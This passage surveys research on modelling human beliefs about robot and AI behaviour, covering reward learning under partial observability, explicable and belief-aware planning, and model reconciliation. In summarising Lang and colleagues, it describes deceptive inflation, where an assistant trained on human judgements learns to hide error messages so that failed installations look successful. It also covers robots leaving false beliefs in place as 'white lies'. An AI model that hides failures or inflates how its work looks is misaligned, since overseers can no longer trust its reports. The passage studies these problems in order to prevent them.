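People can also be wrong about what a robot has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They gave positive feedback for grasping, but the robot learned from it as if they had approved of putting the hand in front of the ball.

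Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add such beliefs to the choice formula. An evaluator sees an observation $o$, such as a video or a log, and gives a probability $B(\sigma \mid o)$ to each run $\sigma$ that might have produced it. The evaluator then compares expected returns:

$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-\beta[\bar G(o_1) - \bar G(o_2)]\bigr)}, \qquad \bar G(o) = \sum_\sigma B(\sigma \mid o)\, G(\sigma).$$

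If evaluators see everything, this is the usual formula, and unlimited comparisons determine the return $G$ up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. If they don't see everything, a learner that uses the usual formula learns $\bar G$ instead, which measures how good a run looks to the evaluators.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant can hide error messages while installing software. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one −5, and that the evaluator thinks a log without errors means success 80 per cent of the time and a hidden failure otherwise. The evaluator then values a clean log at $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 7$ and a log with an error message, which reveals a failure, at −5. An assistant trained on these judgements will therefore learn to hide its errors.

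Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an AI makes people overestimate its performance more than they would if it behaved optimally. In the opposite mistake, overjustification, the AI performs worse in order to stop people from underestimating it, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail. They prove that if a given run always produces the same observation and training leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal, the policy has at least one of these faults.

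A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can do better, but some ambiguity may remain. In the example, the comparisons only reveal that

$$0.8\,G(\text{success}) + 0.2\,G(\text{hidden failure}) - G(\text{open failure}) = 12.$$

The true values of 10, −5 and −5 fit this equation, but so do 5, 15 and −5, which would make a hidden failure better than a success. With the added constraint that hiding a failure doesn't change its value, success must be worth 15 more than failure. In general, the learner can't detect a change to the returns that averages out to zero under every belief the evaluator might form. The ambiguity is harmless if no such change is possible or if it wouldn't alter the best policy. Otherwise, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Lang and colleagues report proof-of-concept experiments in which modelling the evaluator's limited view could improve performance.

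Nobody can list a person's beliefs about every possible run. In the 2025 paper on scalable oversight, Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features that matter to the person. If $R(\omega)$ is the value of feature $\omega$, the evaluator's score and the run's true return are

$$\bar G(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega), \qquad G(\sigma) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\sigma)\,R(\omega),$$

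where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how much of the feature the evaluator thinks is present and $\lambda_\omega(\sigma)$ is how much there really is. The learner knows both of these and infers $R$ from the scores.

In one example, someone evaluates computer code and misses a security flaw in a program that otherwise works. If they notice no flaws in other programs either, their scores don't reveal what they think of flaws, and even a return function that rewards flaws would fit the scores. One program with a flaw they notice is enough to solve this. Suppose they give the first program a score of 3 for working, and a similar program with a visible flaw a score of −7. The flaw must be worth −10, so the learner can correct the first score to −7. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the feature combinations that evaluators believe they see can be added and subtracted to produce every combination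 that can occur.

The learner's description of the person's beliefs can use different features from the person's own, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true description allows and leaves no ambiguity itself. A more flexible description is more likely to represent all these combinations but may leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building the description from the internal features of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

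### Ways to separate the explanations

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they believe, but people find probabilities hard to estimate, and what they say may not match what they assume when they choose. If the customer's answer is off by 5 percentage points, the robot's estimate of the bonus for sand will be off by 5, which is more than the real difference of 4 between the routes. A household robot would also have to ask about many actions in many places, so it makes sense for the robot to ask only when the answer could change what it does.

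Varied environments can provide the same information without questions about probability. The gravel road distinguishes a liking for sand from a fear of ice, and an unbreakable parcel would show how much a customer's caution depends on the damage a slip would cause. However, someone has to find or simulate these situations, and the customer's wishes and beliefs must stay the same in all of them. Variety also can't replace assumptions about how people plan, because someone who always does the opposite of what they want will do so in every environment.

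Informative priors require the least effort from users. Starting from an optimal planner raised the average score in Shah and colleagues' tests from 2.6 to 86.4 per cent. A known connection between two wishes can also replace a piece of feedback. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a program learns which stories a child likes. It needs scores for four stories to work out how much the child values each of four features, but three are enough if it assumes that the value of scariness is always the negative of the value of moral lessons. If that isn't true of a particular child, the program will get scariness wrong, and the mistake won't show up in the three scores.

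A prior has the most influence where the feedback is least informative. Suppose the robot's priors for the expected loss from slipping and for the sand bonus are both normal distributions around 0, with standard deviations of 5 and 20. The customer's choices show that the two quantities add up to 50. The most probable split is in proportion to the variances, 25 and 400, so the robot attributes 2.9 points to the expected loss from slipping and 47.1 to the sand bonus. If the standard deviations were swapped, the robot would reach the opposite conclusion from the same choices, however many times the customer chose between sand and ice.

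## When the person's model changes during the interaction

A customer who has watched the delivery robot cross the frozen pond safely every day for a week has different expectations than on the first day. *Explicable Policy Search* assumes that expectations stay fixed, and the participants in the trial with Elfie and the cliffs only judged plans and never saw the results. A robot in daily use gives people new evidence whenever it moves. If it keeps its first estimate of $M_R^H$, it may keep making detours to allay a fear the customer no longer has.

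### Beliefs as probabilities over robot models

The usual way to describe someone who is unsure about a robot is to list the models they consider possible and give each a probability. When the person observes something, $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each model $M$:

$$P(M \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid M)\,P(M)}{\sum_{M'} P(o \mid M')\,P(M')}.$$

Suppose a customer considers two models equally likely. In one, the robot slips on half its crossings, and in the other it never slips. The customer steers it over the pond and it doesn't slip. The probability of a clean crossing was 0.5 under the first model and 1 under the second, so the probability of the first model falls to

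$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

After $n$ clean crossings it is $1/(2^n + 1)$, and the risk of a slip on the next crossing is half of that. In the customer's model, the ice route is better than the sand only if this risk is below 4 per cent. The risk is 5.6 per cent after three clean crossings and 2.9 per cent after four, so an estimate from the first day would be wrong by the fifth.

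People can also conclude that none of their ideas about a robot is right. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) represents this with an extra "unknown" model that gives every possible behaviour the same small probability. It counts behaviour as explicable if the unknown model is still improbable after the person has seen that behaviour. For example, a customer might start by giving the unknown model a probability of 10 per cent and then see the robot drive in circles. If that behaviour has a probability of 0.001 under both of the customer's other models and 0.01 under the unknown one, the unknown model rises to 53 per cent, and the customer will probably start looking for a new explanation. This makes the robot's problem harder, because the new explanation may not be among the models it considers.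 The paper is theoretical and contains no human data.

### Planning for a belief that will change

In *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, Hanni and Zhang (2021) have the robot predict how its own actions will change what the person expects. In their example, a robot fetching valuables from a burning building has to avoid long corridors near the fire. Its supervisor, who doesn't know this, expects it to start with an item it can reach through such a corridor. When the robot collects a different item first, the supervisor may guess that it is avoiding the corridor, and a later detour around the fire will look normal. The robot should then also avoid a short passage near the fire that it could have used, because using it would confuse the supervisor again.

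The planner starts with a probability for each model the person might hold. For every action in a candidate plan, it updates these probabilities and works out how likely the person was to expect that action next. It looks for the plan $\pi$ with $N$ actions that maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{M} b_t(M)\,P(a_t \mid s_t, M) \;-\; \alpha\, C_{M_R}(\pi),$$

where $b_t(M)$ is the probability the person gives to model $M$ at step $t$, $P(a_t \mid s_t, M)$ is the probability that a plan they would expect under $M$ begins with action $a_t$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on cost. In the published formula, $b_t$ already takes action $a_t$ into account. The score therefore understates how surprising an action was at the moment the person saw it.

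Hanni and Zhang first ran simulations in a world of stacked blocks, with 16 possible models. Over ten problems, the probability of the true model rose steadily but slowly, since most actions made sense under every model. Errors in up to 40 per cent of the observations slowed the rise further. On four other problems, the new planner's plans matched the optimal costs of 4, 6, 8 and 8, while plans based on a fixed belief had costs of 6, 7, 10 and 9.

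They then showed 60 people the schedule of a taxi that had to collect four guests, one guest at a time. Guests who were further away paid double. The participants had heard that it was early morning, so they expected light traffic, but the traffic was heavy and only the taxi had this information. Each group of 20 saw one plan and reported its view of the traffic after each step:

| Plan | Distant guests | Payoff | Explicability score | Participants' view of the traffic |
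|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 2 of 4 | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed |
| Explicable under a fixed belief | 4 of 4 | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light (wrong) |
| Active explicable | 1 of 4 | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy (right) |

The active plan's payoff was 1 point lower, and it left people with the right idea. The explicability scores come from the formula rather than from the participants, so the study is better evidence that the plan informed people than that they found it natural. On a questionnaire, participants reported a lower mental workload with the active plan than with the optimal one ($p = 0.016$), but the difference from the fixed-belief plan ($p = 0.064$) is significant only at the lenient threshold of 0.10 that Hanni and Zhang chose. They also told participants that traffic could affect the taxi's choices and asked about it at every step. Someone who wasn't thinking about traffic might have explained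 the schedule differently.

A robot can also be designed to teach. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, treat the person's beliefs as part of the state that the robot plans over. They predict how these beliefs change with a neural network rather than Bayes' rule, and train it on recordings of 12 people learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures. Ten other people then steered an arm that drifted to one side. When the robot adjusted their commands to teach them about the drift, the commands they gave were closer to optimal than when they learned alone ($p = 0.001$). At first the robot exaggerated the drift, which made it easier to notice but temporarily gave people a false idea of it. The group was small and entirely technical, and better commands are only indirect evidence of better beliefs.

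### People who learn while they give feedback

A robot that learns what someone wants from their demonstrations usually assumes that the person behaves the same way throughout. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, tested what happens when this assumption is wrong. Their simulated demonstrator moved around a 5 × 5 frozen lake with one hole and two rewards. Each reward was worth a whole number from 0 to 4, which made 25 possible reward functions, so the robot initially gave the true one a probability of 4 per cent.

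The demonstrator learned by trial and error. After 181 runs, a robot that assumed the demonstrator's behaviour was fixed still gave the true reward a probability of just over 4 per cent. Treating a demonstrator with fixed behaviour as a learner was about as harmful. A rough model of learning was much better than none. In one case, the robot gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent under a wide range of wrong assumptions about how the demonstrator learned.

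The early runs misled the robot most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording. But rehearsal also discards information about people's preferences. Giles and Chan describe two actions, one that usually produces an apple and one that usually produces a banana. If the outcomes are instead completely random, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. Someone who is still learning might get a banana and then repeat the action, which suggests that they like bananas.

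The same reasoning could help at the frozen pond. A customer who begins to choose the ice after a few safe crossings was probably afraid of a slip, while one who still chooses sand after 50 probably prefers sand. The robot would have to assume that the customer's wishes stayed the same. Giles and Chan used no human data and leave open whether people learn the way their simulated demonstrators do.

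People who teach a robot also form beliefs about how it learns. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) classifies robots by how closely their learning follows the teaching. Its four-point scale covers robots that never learn from the interaction, learn once at the end, learn at intervals, or learn continuously, and some robots combine several of these. The paper rates each system twice, once for when it actually learns and once for when it seems to the teacher to be learning.

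The scale has been applied to 20 studies chosen from the 195 references of an earlier paper. In some, a robot's scripted movements and glances convinced people that it was learning when it wasn't, and people changed their demonstrations accordingly. Teachers tended to give repetitive demonstrations to robots that learned only at the end, because they couldn't see what was still missing. In one study, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, and people put more value on showing it varied examples even though it hadn't learned anything yet.

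A delay in learning could mislead a robot that infers $M_R^H$ from corrections. A customer who corrects the robot's route on Monday and sees the same route on Tuesday may conclude that corrections don't work and stop making them. The robot could then mistake the silence for approval. Dallas and colleagues collected no new human data, and their review is neither systematic nor large enough to show how strong these effects are.

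### Partners who respond to what they infer

When a person and a robot work together, the person's changing beliefs affect the task. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a person and an AI agent move around a grid. Each can reach one star and one triangle, and they score only if both end up at the same shape. They can't talk, so each has to work out the other's goal from its moves.

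Yu and colleagues trained a network on the moves of 190 people. It predicted 79 per cent of new moves, compared with 45 per cent for a model that assumed people take the shortest path. They then assumed that people interpret an agent's moves as if a typical person had made them, and update their beliefs about its goal by Bayes' rule. In a test, 300 people guessed the goals of ordinary agents correctly only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, when chance was 50 per cent. The participants did best with agents that had used this belief model to learn to make their goals obvious.

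In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five agents. The agent that had trained with simulated partners that inferred its goal scored significantly higher than the other four, including one that had trained with a model of people's behaviour but not of their beliefs ($p < 0.0001$). On one map, it first moved towards the star, and 10 of its 12 partners went to the star too. An agent that had trained only with copies of itself gave no clear sign of its goal, and only 5 of its 13 partners chose the same shape as it did.

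In the simulations, the belief-aware agent did worse than the agent with only the behaviour model when partners ignored its moves, scoring 0.58 against 0.63. A robot therefore has to know whether the person is paying attention. Yu and colleagues also assume that the way people make inferences doesn't change, though they acknowledge that long experience with an AI system might change it.

In that game, both sides gained when the person understood the agent. On the road, people may use what they learn against a robot. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive in a simulator while an autonomous car tried to merge in front of them, 20 times with each of three controllers. People increasingly refused to let the car in when its controller was predictable and accommodating, and they became more cautious when it was deliberately hard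 to predict. The third controller switched to unpredictable behaviour when fewer than 60 per cent of its recent merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

The switching controller held drivers back more than the accommodating one ($p < 0.01$), and its results didn't differ significantly from the unpredictable one's. Median trust on a 7-point scale was 5 for the accommodating controller, 3 for the switching one and 2 for the unpredictable one. Mun and colleagues also report that the car tracked drivers' beliefs accurately. This is weak evidence about what people thought, because they never asked drivers for their beliefs and instead calculated the "true" values from the recordings, using many of the same assumptions as the car.

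### Correcting both models in conversation

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dialogue in which the robot and the person can correct each other, whereas most work on explanation assumes that the robot's model is right. The dialogue starts when the person interrupts or when the robot detects that the person isn't doing what it predicted. If the robot starts it, the robot describes the difference and asks about it. A language model then determines from the person's answer whether the robot or the person lacks a fact. The robot either updates its planning model and reports the change, or tells the person the missing fact and asks them to repeat it. The two are reconciled when each predicts the other's behaviour closely enough.

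Moorman and colleagues plan to test this by having people organise a dinner party with a robot. They will measure the distance between the two models by counting the facts that would have to change to make them the same. For example, if only the person knows about a guest's allergy and only the robot knows that the dishwasher is full, the distance is 2. The paper reports no results.

The planned test uses models that are incomplete but never wrong, so combining the facts from both sides gives the truth. But at the frozen pond, the customer's "it will slip" and the robot's "my tyres grip" contradict each other, so only one can be kept. If the language model keeps the customer's claim, the conversation will add a false belief to $M_R$. A robot should probably check such claims against its own record of crossings before accepting them.

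Dialogue also requires a shared vocabulary. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) studies robots that a person guides one action at a time, and it assumes that the names in the robot's models mean something in English. A person would struggle to answer a question about a missing "object blob", so the robot needs a name like "green mug".

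### When expected behaviour confirms a mistake

A robot that does what people expect also gives them evidence that they were right. Suppose the customer at the pond again thinks the robot is equally likely to slip or not, and assumes that it knows its own tyres and is noisily rational with $\beta = 0.1$. A robot that slips would take the sand 99 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't would take it 40 per cent of the time. A single drive over the sand therefore raises the customer's probability that the robot slips from 50 to 71 per cent, and five drives raise it to 99 per cent. If the customer then steered the robot over the ice, they would need to see 11 clean crossings instead of four before the ice became the better route in their model.

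The taxi study suggests that this happens with real people, since those who saw the plan they expected still believed at the end that traffic was light. Sreedharan and colleagues write that one could call explicable behaviour a white lie when the person's model is wrong. They suggest a stricter version, in which the robot picks whichever of its own optimal plans is closest to what the person expects. This would still leave a false belief in place, but only by omission. The delivery robot has just one optimal route, so under this rule it would have to cross the ice.

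The robot has more reason to explain when it will meet the same person repeatedly. For a single delivery, it should explain if $\alpha$, the weight on its own loss, is above 0.25. Over 100 deliveries, the loss from the sand is 100 times as large, but one explanation is enough if the customer remembers it, so the threshold falls to 0.0025. Explaining is also better if the person will use the belief for other decisions, such as whether the robot can deliver medicine when the sand route is closed. Adapting remains reasonable for a stranger who will see the robot only once.

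The customer may not believe the explanation, especially if it comes from a company that wants to sell robots. The robot could then offer to cross the pond with an empty tray while the customer watches.
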